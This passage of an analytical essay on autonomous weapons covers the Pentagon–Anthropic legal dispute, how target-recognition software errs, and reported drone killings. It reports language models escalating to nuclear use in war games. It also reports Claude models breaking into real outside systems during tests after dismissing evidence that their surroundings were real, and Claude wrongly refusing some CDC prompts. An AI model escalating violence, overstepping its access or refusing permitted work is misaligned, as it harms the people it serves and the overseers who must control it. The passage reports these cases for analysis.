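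The department has said that it does not want weapons that operate without human involvement, and NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the department says it does not intend to use Claude for either excluded purpose. If so, the two sides disagreed less about the weapons than about who should set the limits. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the department had many other vendors who would never hold "any veto power" over it. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* defends that view, arguing that a company embedded in military systems should not keep a private veto over lawful operations, because the people who set the terms of war should be accountable to the public.

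That argument has force, since nobody elected Anthropic. But "lawful" is a weak limit on autonomous weapons in particular. The department's directive already permits weapons that target people if senior officials approve. The president has ordered a revision of that directive, so a vendor that accepts all lawful uses is also accepting whatever the department's policy later allows.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he said, the department would designate the company a "supply chain risk", or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it. On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the department designated the company a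 supply chain risk within days.

### What the courts decided

The government relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In March, Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the designation under one of the laws, and on 27 August she ruled mostly for Anthropic. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising its views on AI. She wrote that the department could choose another supplier but could not ban its contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

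The federal appeals court in Washington, which dealt with the other law, declined on 8 April to suspend the designation while the case continued. In its order, reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the court said Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses had prompted the designation, whereas Lin would later stress the company's public criticism. On 25 September the same court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The ruling allows the Pentagon to go on removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work, Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

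Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic's supporters in the case include retired senior officers and, in a personal capacity, employees of OpenAI and Google.

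The two courts took opposite views of how far an army can trust a model that somebody else trained, which matters for any autonomous weapon run by a language model. Neither court had to decide whether such a model is fit for that job. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority in Washington that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national-security work. Lin found no evidence for that fear. Anthropic had no back door into the models that the department used and could not see how the department used them. Its ban on lethal autonomous warfare was a contractual promise, and it had no technical means of enforcing its policy.

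Lin also recorded the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. This helps Anthropic in court, but it provides little reassurance about using these models in weapons, because a buyer cannot inspect any of them to find out what it will do.

### How models behave in simulated wars and real tests

Amodei's claim about reliability rests on Anthropic's own training and testing. The most detailed public evidence on how language models handle the use of force comes from simulations in which they act as national leaders, not drones. In the largest recent study, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

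On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both models moved at the same time. The options ranged from surrender through conventional attacks to all-out nuclear war, and the simulation described them to the models in words, without numbers ranking them. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to represent an accident, and told only that model.

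The models readily used nuclear weapons. Claude escalated to tactical nuclear strikes or beyond in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, Claude never did, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice only because the simulated accidents escalated its choices. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting position.

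GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one, and its win rate rose from zero to 75%. Payne cautions that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. Opponents that had predicted restraint from GPT-5.2's earlier moves were unprepared when it escalated. In one game, Claude held a commanding position one turn before the deadline and interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier caution as weakening resolve, and GPT-5.2 then won with a strategic nuclear threat.

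The study had no human players to compare with the models, but Payne cites a 2024 experiment by Lamparth and colleagues that simulated a crisis between the United States and China. In that experiment, language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

The rates of nuclear use are almost useless for predicting what a model would do with a drone. The models were playing a game that one side had to win, with invented countries and no real victims, and they never had to decide whether a particular person was a soldier. All three models also date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones. The effect of the deadline is more relevant. A time limit is meant as a safeguard, but an order to clear a trench within twenty minutes also gives the model a deadline. An army that tested the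 model only on missions without a time limit could badly misjudge how it would behave under one.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to conceal their actions.

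These were software tasks, and four incidents are too few to show how often a model would make the same mistake. The testers had also given the models false information, but false information is common in war. A commander may tell a weapon that civilians have left a village when some are still there, and the weapon's cameras may then show children in a yard. A narrow drone would keep comparing shapes with its profile. A language model might do better because it can detect that the briefing and the pictures conflict, but not if it then dismisses the conflict and carries on. Of the two bodies of evidence, this one bears more directly on weapons, because the models acted on real systems and misjudged the facts they had.

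### Should a weapon be able to refuse?

Armies depend on soldiers to obey orders, but also to refuse those that are plainly unlawful. A weapon that can refuse orders might reject a lawful one in the middle of a battle. But if the weapon cannot refuse, only the people who plan the attack and launch the weapon are left to refuse an unlawful order, because the weapon has replaced the soldier who might have disobeyed it.

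Amodei wrote that, without proper oversight, fully autonomous weapons could not be relied upon to exercise the critical judgement that professional troops show every day. An essay he published in January 2026 had gone further, calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". In a comment below the February statement, Jacobine wrote that dictators have historically had to worry that ordinary soldiers would refuse to shoot their compatriots, or would shoot the dictator instead. With autonomous weapons, Jacobine argued, a small staff could run a military dictatorship or organise a massacre.

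Soldiers often obey unlawful orders, so the safeguard is already weaker than this suggests. But the number of people who must obey still matters. A ruler who needs a thousand soldiers to fire on a crowd has to worry about each of them, and even a few refusals may spread. With a thousand drones, the ruler needs only the people who launch and maintain them.

Order-following weapons don't solve this problem. A searching drone with a fixed profile is easier to predict than a language model, but it would never refuse an order to strike everyone in a village who matched the profile. A general-purpose model might refuse, because developers could train it to reject attacks on civilians and it would not act out of fear of punishment or a desire for revenge. But copies of one model would largely make the same judgement, whereas soldiers each make their own. Anyone who persuaded one copy that a massacre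 was a lawful attack could probably persuade the rest in the same way.

Using a general-purpose model also changes who decides when the weapon should refuse. A soldier who disobeys can explain the decision to a court martial. A model's refusals come mostly from its training, so a private company may have settled them years earlier without knowing anything about the battle. This strengthens the Pentagon's complaint about vetoes, because a trained refusal can stop a drone in flight, which a contract cannot do. It is also why Bellaby doubted that armies would want a machine that can refuse.

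Mistaken refusals do happen. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. Lin found no sign that this was intentional, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix it. A public health agency can wait for a fix, but soldiers under fire who are relying on a drone may not survive the delay.

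Designers could reduce the problem by letting the model call off strikes but not choose targets. People would set the target profile, the area and the time limit. The model could spare a man who had dropped his rifle, but it could not add an unarmed man with a radio to the list of targets. A wrong refusal could still lead to deaths, so the unit would need to know about it at once, and someone would need the authority to overrule the model. An officer could use that authority to carry out an unlawful attack, but would have to do so personally, and the weapon could record it.

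## How does a weapon recognise a person, and what does it fail to recognise?

A weapon can avoid attacking a man who has dropped his rifle only if its software can detect that he has dropped it, which is much harder than detecting the man. "Recognising people" can mean five tasks: detecting a human being, telling a soldier from a civilian, telling a friend from an enemy, judging what someone is doing, and identifying a named individual. Software that does well at one may be useless at another because each task depends on different evidence, some of which never appears on camera.

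### From an image to a score

A digital image is a grid of numbers that record visible light in a colour image and infrared radiation in a thermal one. Warm bodies give off more infrared than cooler ones. According to *Multimodal Object Detection Under Sparse Forest-Canopy Occlusion* (2026), people often stand out against natural backgrounds in thermal images, especially in poor light, while colour images provide structure, texture and context. A thermal camera may therefore find someone in the dark but show little of what they are wearing.

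Detection software, now usually a neural network, converts the grid into a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. The network's first layers detect simple patterns such as edges, and later layers combine these into larger ones, such as a head above shoulders. Developers train the network on thousands of images in which they have boxed and labelled the people, and it then gives a high "person" score to parts of a new image that resemble those examples. A score of 0.93 can be read as a 93% chance that a person is present only if someone has checked that such detections are right 93% of the time in conditions like those where the weapon will operate.

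*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the American think tank CSIS, divides military target recognition into three steps. The software detects something of interest, classifies it (as a person or a vehicle, for example), and tracks it as it moves.

Developers or users also choose a threshold, the lowest score that counts as a match. With a lower threshold, the system finds more people but also mistakes more rocks and bushes for people. In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) measured this trade-off with a small standard detector on aerial images from mountain search exercises. Lowering the threshold increased the share of people found from 45% to 53%, but also increased false detections from 0.87 to 1.68 per image.

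A rescue team can accept a low threshold for detecting people because a false alarm only means that someone has to look again. An autonomous weapon that makes the same mistake fires without anyone checking. A higher threshold would prevent some of these mistakes, but it would also leave more enemy soldiers alive, so a unit under attack has a reason to lower it.

### Counting the mistakes

Three measures describe how often a system is right or wrong. *Recall* is the share of real targets that it flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged things that are real targets. The *false-positive rate* is the share of non-targets that it wrongly flags. If TP is the number of targets correctly flagged, FN the number missed, FP the number of non-targets wrongly flagged and TN the number correctly left alone, then:

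- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

*What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) uses the *false discovery rate*, the share of detections that are wrong, which is one minus precision. It is easy to confuse with the false-positive rate, which can be very different. Researchers who test detectors on images often report false detections per image instead of a false-positive rate, because nobody can count all the patches of empty ground that the software correctly ignored.

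What counts as a mistake also depends on the task. When a person detector draws a box around a farmer, the result is correct in a test of person detection, even if a weapon should not attack that farmer. A high score for detecting people is therefore no evidence that a weapon would attack the right ones.

### Detecting a human being

A weapon recognises a person by outline, heat and movement, and the results depend heavily on how large the person appears in the image. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors on 3,316 frames of unpublished military footage from France and Norway. The researchers came from institutes such as TNO and Fraunhofer and from arms companies, including Rheinmetall and Kongsberg. They scored the detectors by average precision,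 which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of targets found, across all confidence thresholds. Every unmodified detector scored at least 58% on people who appeared larger than about 96 by 96 pixels. None scored above 10% on people and vehicles that were filmed from the air and appeared smaller than 32 by 32 pixels.

Those figures probably understate what a military system could do. None of the detectors had been trained on military images, and the scoring required each box to fit its target closely, which a weapon may not need. Larger models did better than smaller ones, but a small drone can carry only a limited computer.

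Venkat and Anjali trained their detector on thermal images taken by drones. On recordings they had held back for testing, it found 54.5% of the people, with about one false detection for every seven images. They also filmed people in colour with a drone. With the drone at 117 metres, a person in red walking along a gravel trail was among the detector's 16 best candidates in up to 92% of the frames. With the drone at 60 metres or higher, that figure never exceeded 7.5% for someone in ordinary clothes lying or sitting still. When the person wore a bright vest, it reached up to 95% at 60 metres and 100% at 90 metres. The footage came from one site and showed one or two people, and height, pose and cover all changed between clips, so it doesn't establish which of these made the difference.

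Under the right conditions, a drone can find people who are still and hidden. Venkat and Anjali cite a 2021 experiment in which a drone combined many thermal images to remove the foliage hiding people from the picture. It found 38 of 42 hidden people, with one false alert. But it flew at about 35 metres altitude and one metre per second, which would make it an easy target over a battlefield.

### Telling soldiers from civilians

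Software can learn to detect the uniforms, helmets, weapons and military vehicles that soldiers may have, but a camera cannot record civilian status. A civilian may wear army surplus clothing or carry a hunting rifle, and a fighter may wear jeans and leave his weapon indoors.

Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, trained a detector on 1,700 drone images with seven classes, including "soldier", "tank" and "vehicle". On greyscale versions of the images, its precision was 73% and its recall 67% across all classes. The dataset has no class for civilians, so these results don't show how often the detector would mistake a civilian for a soldier. A detector trained this way can only label a farmer "soldier" or leave him unlabelled.

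The same gap appears in a kit from the Ukrainian company ZIR System that adds target recognition to strike drones. According to CSIS, its developers trained it on open-source data. The target types CSIS lists include infantry, civilian cars and tanks, but not civilians on foot.

Developers could also train the software to detect weapons. *Confidence Aware SSD Ensemble with Weighted Boxes Fusion for Weapon Detection* (2025) uses 15,251 images of handguns, heavier weapons such as rifles, and knives. A detector trained on such images can identify what appears to be a rifle in someone's hands, but it can't determine why the person is holding it. In a 2019 briefing, Article 36 argued that detecting a firearm would not be enough to make its holder a valid target, even when combined with data on the person's clothing, gestures, height and location. It calls such features "proxy indicators" because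 the weapon measures them instead of the person's legal status.

Lieutenant Colonel Alan Schuller of the US Marine Corps is more open to lethal AI, but argues in *Artificial Intelligence Effecting Human Decisions to Kill* that machines do best at goals that people can express in numbers. An unmanned submarine that hunts enemy submarines could have such a goal, and its surroundings make the legal standards easier to meet. "Do not kill more than five civilians" is also a numerical goal, but it is useful only if the machine can tell who is a civilian.

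### Telling friends from enemies

Two armies may wear similar camouflage, carry similar rifles and fight at close range. Soldiers use armbands, insignia, location and radio contact to tell friend from enemy, and most of this is hard to see from above. Neither Liezenga and colleagues nor Shuvo and colleagues tested whether a system could tell the two sides apart, since the first study put everyone in one "person" class and the second put all soldiers in one class.

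StrategyPage's *Ukraine Creates a Killer Robot* (2023) reports that the AI in a gun turret from the Ukrainian company DevDroid could determine whether a soldier was Ukrainian or Russian, and that the operator could cancel a decision to fire. The company was more cautious in a later BBC Ukraine interview with an employee called Vadym, relayed in Shevchuk's *Artificial intelligence is already on the front lines*. Its remotely controlled machine guns detect and track people automatically, but it has disabled automatic fire because the AI might mistake a Ukrainian soldier in a similar uniform for an enemy. "We can turn it on," Vadym said, but the company needed more experience and feedback from troops to understand when this would be safe.

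DevDroid's stated reason is the danger to its own side. Troops' feedback is useful for assessing that danger, because a unit notices when a gun hits one of its own members. But it is a poor guide to how often the gun would hit civilians or enemies trying to surrender, since the people best placed to report those mistakes may be dead or on the other side of the front line.

In June 2026, human pilots still decided whether Ukraine's ground robots fired at Russian soldiers, according to the Italian newspaper Il Post, which added "for now" (*L'Ucraina sta mettendo migliaia di questi robot da guerra*, 2026).

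### Judging what someone is doing

A soldier who is surrendering or badly wounded usually wears the same uniform as one who is fighting. The visible differences are in posture, movement and objects, such as raised hands, a white flag, a dropped weapon or a bandage. Much of this evidence depends on what happened a few seconds earlier. A man lying in a ditch may have collapsed from his wounds or be aiming a rifle, and a single image may not show which.

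Medical staff often wear a protective emblem such as the red cross, which makes them easier to recognise. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) shows standard software finding the emblem on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. It also describes recognising basic signs of surrender, and potentially people who are out of the fight, as within reach of AI, with problems ranging "from easy to difficult, but not impossible". Large printed symbols are at the easy end of that range, so finding them is little evidence that software can recognise wounded people.

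Most protected people wear no emblem. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) points out that an autonomous weapon would have to recognise them as surrendering, wounded or unarmed, and tell them apart from soldiers waiting in ambush. The organisation Article 36 doubts that software can capture a category like *hors de combat*, because applying it requires judgement about the particular situation. Even with a clear legal rule on what counts as surrender, the weapon would need evidence that the rule applied.

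None of the detection tests described so far measured this ability. In the military footage that Liezenga and colleagues used, a person firing a rifle and a person with raised hands would both be labelled "person". They noted that a human operator would still have to assess the threat.

The low detection rate for motionless people in Venkat and Anjali's footage adds another problem. A weapon won't target a wounded soldier its software misses, but he could still die when it strikes someone beside him, and the software can't count him among the people that strike would harm.

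### Identifying a named individual

Software can compare a person's face, body shape and way of walking with stored images of known people. The survey *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) calls identification from aerial footage very challenging, even for humans.

Liu, Chimitt and colleagues (2025), in *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range*, tested a system called FarSight that combines all three kinds of evidence. FarSight came out of an American intelligence agency's research programme. The programme's footage includes people filmed from drones and from up to 1,000 metres away. The main test used difficult footage of 424 people. When the right person was certain to be on the list and their face was visible, FarSight placed them among its top 20 candidates 95.5% of the time.

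A weapon would face a harder task, because most people in its view would not be on its list. In a test that included unlisted people, with the threshold set so that only 1% of searches for them returned a false match, FarSight missed 44.9% of the listed people when their faces were visible and 69.3% when they were not. In a separate 2025 evaluation by the US standards institute NIST, FarSight missed 32%, while three other systems, two of them commercial, missed between 53% and 66%. The stored images in the NIST evaluation included high-quality portraits, which may explain why FarSight did better than in the first test.

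If software with a false-match rate of only 1% checked 10,000 passers-by for one wanted man, it would wrongly match about 100 people and might still miss him. Even a correct match would not show whether he had just surrendered.

### How many of the people flagged are the wrong ones?

As the wanted-man example shows, an error rate is of little use unless the user knows who is present. Suppose a system flags 95% of fighters and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. These figures and those in the table below are invented for illustration.

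In a village with 50 fighters and 950 civilians, the system would on average flag 47.5 fighters and 47.5 civilians. Half of the people it flagged would be civilians, even though it wrongly flags only 5% of civilians. Statisticians call this a base-rate effect because it depends on the share of fighters in the population.

| People present | Share of protected people flagged | Fighters flagged | Protected people flagged | Protected people among all those flagged |
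|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 fighters, 950 civilians | 5% | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 50 fighters, 950 civilians | 1% | 47.5 | 9.5 | About 17% |
| 950 fighters, 50 civilians | 5% | 902.5 | 2.5 | About 0.3% |
| 950 fighters, 50 wounded or surrendering soldiers | 80% | 902.5 | 40 | About 4% |

Among the people the weapon classifies as fighters, the fraction who are not fighters is f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + rp], where p is the fraction of those present who are fighters, r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate. For the village, both terms in the denominator are 0.0475, so the result is one half.

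The same software could therefore be fairly precise over a front line that civilians have left but disastrous in a town. This is a reason to strictly limit where an army may use an order-following weapon. It also means an army cannot tell from a manufacturer's accuracy figure alone whether the weapon is safe to use in a particular place.

The last row replaces the 50 civilians with 50 wounded or surrendering soldiers. They still wear the uniforms that the software was trained to detect, so the example assumes that it flags 80% of them. The weapon would therefore attack 40 of these 50 protected soldiers. But there are so many fighters that only about 4% of the people flagged are protected, and a commander might be satisfied with a precision of 96%.

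An attack also changes the mix of people present. In the trench from the earlier example, nearly everyone might be fighting when the searching drone arrives. After the first explosions, more of those left will be wounded or trying to surrender, so a larger share of the weapon's later strikes will be against protected people, even if its software performs exactly as before.

False detections also add up, because a drone searching for twenty minutes checks thousands of images. Venkat and Anjali tested one arrangement in which a larger model on the ground rechecked the detector's 16 best candidates. At the stricter setting, this raised recall from 44.9% to 53.7%, but there were still 0.64 false detections per image. At two images a second, that is about 77 a minute, though many might be repeated detections of the same rock. Requiring a match in several successive images can remove some of these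 errors, but not those caused by an object that looks like a person from every angle the drone sees.

### Why test results don't carry over to the battlefield

Some tests are easier than they appear because a detector can train on images nearly identical to the test images, such as drone images taken seconds apart. In a public set of thermal drone images, Venkat and Anjali found that the standard split put images from every recording block into both the training set and the test set. Their own small experimental detector found 32.7% of the people with that split, but 12.3% when they kept whole blocks out of training. They call the comparison exploratory because they had chosen some of the detector's settings using images from blocks they later held back. Other differences between the two tests may also have contributed to the gap. In a public copy of the mountain search images, 66 of the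 103 test images were exact duplicates of training images.

A threshold may not suit a new place either. At new locations, the standard detector made 1.7 to 3.4 times as many false detections per image as the researchers had allowed for.

A detector can perform much worse in a real search than on test images. Venkat and Anjali describe one that had achieved 78.6% precision and 84.0% recall on the mountain search images. When Manzini and Murphy applied it to 18,759 frames from the search for Patricia Wu-Murad, a missing hiker, it produced no useful lead, missed members of the search team, and labelled bushes, rocks and branches as people.

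War adds conditions that most test images lack. *Active Visual Perception* (2025), discussing rescue drones, notes that smoke, tree cover, damaged buildings and poor light can all block a camera's view of the ground. CSIS lists fog, rain, snow, darkness and dense towns among the difficulties in Ukraine, along with the decoys and camouflage that both armies use to deceive people and software. It argues that well-trained AI can find some camouflaged targets that a human would miss, but reports that advanced algorithms and experienced operators often get confused in towns.

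Camouflage can make an object hard to identify without making it hard to detect. In the photographs used by *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), camouflaged military vehicles mostly remained clearly visible, but the covering obscured the details that distinguish one type from another. Similarly, dust or a heavy coat might hide a person's insignia or bandage but not their outline, so a weapon would still detect them as a target but miss the evidence for sparing them.

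Researchers sometimes imitate bad conditions by editing images, which is a weak substitute for testing in real ones. Shuvo and colleagues made their "thermal" images by converting ordinary photographs to greyscale and recolouring them to look like heat images. These images contain no heat data, so the 75% precision they report for this version is weak evidence of how the detector would perform with a thermal camera. On images with mild artificial fog, blur and changes in contrast, the detector had a precision of 62% and a recall of 56%, even though they had trained it on images altered in the same way.

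Reports from Ukraine differ on the range at which weapons can recognise targets. CSIS puts the average in combat at 1 kilometre, based partly on interviews with manufacturers. But a Ukrainian drone maker cited in the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) said that the cameras on small attack drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres, and called the technology "raw". Different cameras and targets may explain some of the difference. The institute also describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. People may be harder to recognise, because they are smaller than armoured vehicles and change shape as they move.

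These reports are over a year old or rely on older equipment, and more data should help. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that military systems still need training on military images, and few armies have more of those than Ukraine's. Shevchuk reports that Ukraine's deputy defence minister told the BBC the military received over 50,000 videos from the front every month. But the enemy can change its uniforms, equipment and decoys, and CSIS says recognition software needs continuous updates to stay accurate. Each update changes what the software identifies as a match, so developers would have to retest it before relying on the old error rates.

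### Unequal errors

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. In the imaginary village, the software wrongly flagged 5% of 950 civilians. That average could come from wrongly flagging 3% of 900 civilians and 41% of the other 50.

Such differences can come from people's assumptions. Article 36 cites criticism of American signature strikes, in which attackers choose people by their behaviour. Critics said the categories behind the strikes depended on sex and race and gave civilian men "of military age" less protection. Software trained on records of those strikes would probably learn the same pattern. Differences can also arise by accident, when the training images show few people from some group or show them in only one setting.

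People with disabilities could face several of these errors, though there is little direct evidence of how often. A crutch may look like a long weapon from above. Someone with a paralysed arm cannot raise both hands, so software trained to recognise that gesture may not register their surrender. A deaf person may keep walking after a loudspeaker orders everyone to stop, and software might treat this as a threat. A system that learned human outlines mostly from people standing or walking may miss a wheelchair user. This could prevent a direct attack on them, but it would also leave them out of any estimate of who is near the target.

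The published tests do not show how large these differences are. Liezenga and colleagues reported results by viewpoint and target size, and Shuvo and colleagues reported them by type of image, but neither group reported them by sex, age, skin colour or disability. Measuring the differences would take a lot of data. For example, to be 95% confident that the error rate for wheelchair users is below 1%, testers would need about 300 independent examples without a single error. Frames of the same person would not count as independent examples.

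## Have autonomous weapons already attacked people?

Under the ICRC's definition, autonomous weapons have attacked people for well over a century, because the definition includes anti-personnel mines, which kill without further human intervention. It is harder to establish whether weapons that search for people with a camera and software have also done so. One report from Libya and two from Ukraine suggest that they have. The Libyan report relies on confidential sources, while the other two rely on one businessman's account of a Ukrainian test and the wreckage of a Russian drone.

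### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter made by the Turkish state-owned company STM. It dives at a target and detonates an explosive charge nearby. An operator can fly it manually, or it can steer itself with a camera and machine-learning software, which STM has advertised for use against both vehicles and people. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis, describes it as anti-personnel by design. By contrast, Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition from the 1980s, can circle for up to nine hours but dives only on radar transmitters.

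The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitors an arms embargo, described a 2020 offensive by the Government of National Accord, which had UN backing and Turkish weapons. The government's forces broke out of Tripoli and drove back Khalifa Haftar's army. The Panel wrote that armed drones "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 hunted down supply convoys and retreating soldiers. It said the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data link to the operator, which it called a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

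News outlets went further than the Panel and took this to mean that a robot might have hunted people by itself for the first time. Because the Panel wrote "or", its account leaves open whether a Kargu-2 or a remotely piloted drone made any particular attack. The weapon may also have had a data link, even if it could attack without one. If the link was down, an operator could still have marked the target beforehand, although the word "find" suggests that the drone searched for the target itself.

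The Panel also did not write that a Kargu-2 killed anyone. In a 2021 article for The Verge, which Rešlová reproduces in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the journalist James Vincent took the Panel's phrase "significant casualties" to refer to Haftar's troops. In the Panel's text, the phrase directly follows a mention of Pantsir S-1 air-defence systems and apparently refers to those. The retreating soldiers probably did suffer losses, but howitzers and rocket launchers supported the same offensive, so deaths alone would not show which weapon was responsible. The date of the attack is also uncertain. The offensive began on 27 March 2020, and accounts often place the attack in that month, but the Panel lists 27 May as the date it identified the delivery of Kargu-2 drones.

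The Panel based its account of the fighting on confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission in Libya, two think-tank papers, social media commentary and its own analysis. It did not say which of these supported the sentence about programming, so nobody outside the Panel can check it.

Turkey denied the story. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, Ismail Demir, then the head of the country's defence procurement agency, said Turkey could technically field such a capability but attacked only targets it had identified with complete certainty. According to the EurAsian Times, STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, said an operator presses a button to attack and can cancel at any time before the strike. Both men had an interest in denying the story. Demir was also describing the procedures of the Turkish armed forces, which Turkey's Libyan allies may not have followed.

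Experts disagreed about how to read the Panel's report. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, thought it "heavily implies" that machine learning played a part in the attacks. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, accepted that the Kargu-2 could operate autonomously but said that "we don't necessarily know if it was" doing so. Witnesses would not have settled the matter because, as UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* points out, an autonomous drone looks just like any other from the ground. Records from the drone or its operator might show who chose the target, but none are public. Kargu-2 drones probably took part in the fighting, but it is unproven that one of them selected a person to attack.

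### The Ukrainian test of 2024

The most direct claim that autonomous drones have killed people appeared in New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* on 10 June 2026. It came from Alexander Kokhanovskyy. Smith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* describes him as a professional gamer and games entrepreneur who has moved into drones. Kokhanovskyy said that Ukrainian forces had sent ten quadcopters several kilometres to a set area near the front, where the drones switched to what he called "Terminator Mode" and attacked whatever their software found. They sent back no video and had no link for calling them off.

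Later accounts differ on the details. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates the test to around the middle of 2024 and places it near Chasiv Yar, a contested town west of Bakhmut. Others place it near Bakhmut, on the same stretch of front. The best source for the number killed is Kokhanovskyy's own phrase, "a couple of soldiers, one truck", quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) gives the toll as two soldiers, which is a fair reading but more precise than his casual remark.

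The Ukrainians had no video of the attack, so they sent piloted drones to look at the area afterwards. Their footage could show bodies and a wrecked truck, but not what had caused the damage, and many other weapons were in use on that part of the front. It also could not show whether the attacking drones had aimed at the soldiers or the truck, or whether either man had been trying to surrender. What happened to the rest of the ten drones is unclear. They may have missed, crashed, or hit something that nobody found.

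Kokhanovskyy's role is also unclear. Niles, in *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, writes that the drones were Kokhanovskyy's and that his company has not repeated the trial. The Hungarian site PCWPlus reports in *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat* that his present company, Aero Center, took no part, though he says he has first-hand knowledge of the project. The Hungarian account is more specific and probably more accurate. If so, his statement that the test was never repeated covers only tests he would have heard about.

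He also has a commercial interest, because he is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs a person only for the last step, and he wants Ukraine to relax its rules on autonomy. But he was describing something those rules forbid, at an event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy in London, which makes it less likely that he invented it. His account is plausible and detailed, but he is the only source for it.

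The Ukrainian government has not confirmed it, and officially says it fields no weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Military officials did not answer New Scientist's questions about the test. Officials at the London event said that people make the final decision, although the government was talking to companies about loosening the rules. Tom's Hardware describes the present rule as a ban on fully autonomous targeting of *humans* in the final stage of an interception, which fits Ukraine's practice better than Small Wars Journal's description of it as a ban on AI in that stage. The latter cannot be quite right, because Ukraine openly buys drones that use AI to steer themselves into a target. The boundary is still loose, since CSIS found that Ukraine had no formal definition of an autonomous weapon in law or policy.

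If the test happened as Kokhanovskyy described it, the drones were following an order with an extremely broad target description. People chose the area, the moment and the class of target, which was everything, or in practice everything the software could detect. The drones did not form an aim of their own or work out who posed a threat, so they resemble the imaginary searching drone rather than the trench guard. Like an artillery barrage, an attack under such an order does not distinguish between people, so it is only as discriminate as the choice of area.

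### A Russian drone that killed three people

On 25 August 2026, Katola (2026) reported a similar case on the Russian side in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*. Katola's outlet, the Ukrainian news site Euromaidan Press, classed the attack as a strike on civilians. In the wreckage, Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that can run neural networks on board, and object-recognition software that the Russians had not encrypted. Two days later, Ачкасова (2026) wrote in *Роботи-вбивці літатимуть у небі* that Russia was already using drones controlled by an experimental AI system that chooses its own target. Ukraine's military intelligence had made a similar claim in 2025 about Russia's V2U drone.

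The investigators had the drone itself, which is stronger evidence than anyone has produced for Libya, and readable code can reveal what kinds of object it was built to recognise. But a drone that only follows a target marked by its operator could carry the same computer and much the same software. To show that this drone selected its own target, the investigators would need evidence from the flight, such as a log with no operator command. The three deaths do not prove that the drone was searching for people. Its software may have matched a vehicle or a building, in which case it was an anti-materiel weapon that killed civilians. The finding also comes from one side in the war, which has good reason to publicise it.

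### Sentry guns with an automatic mode

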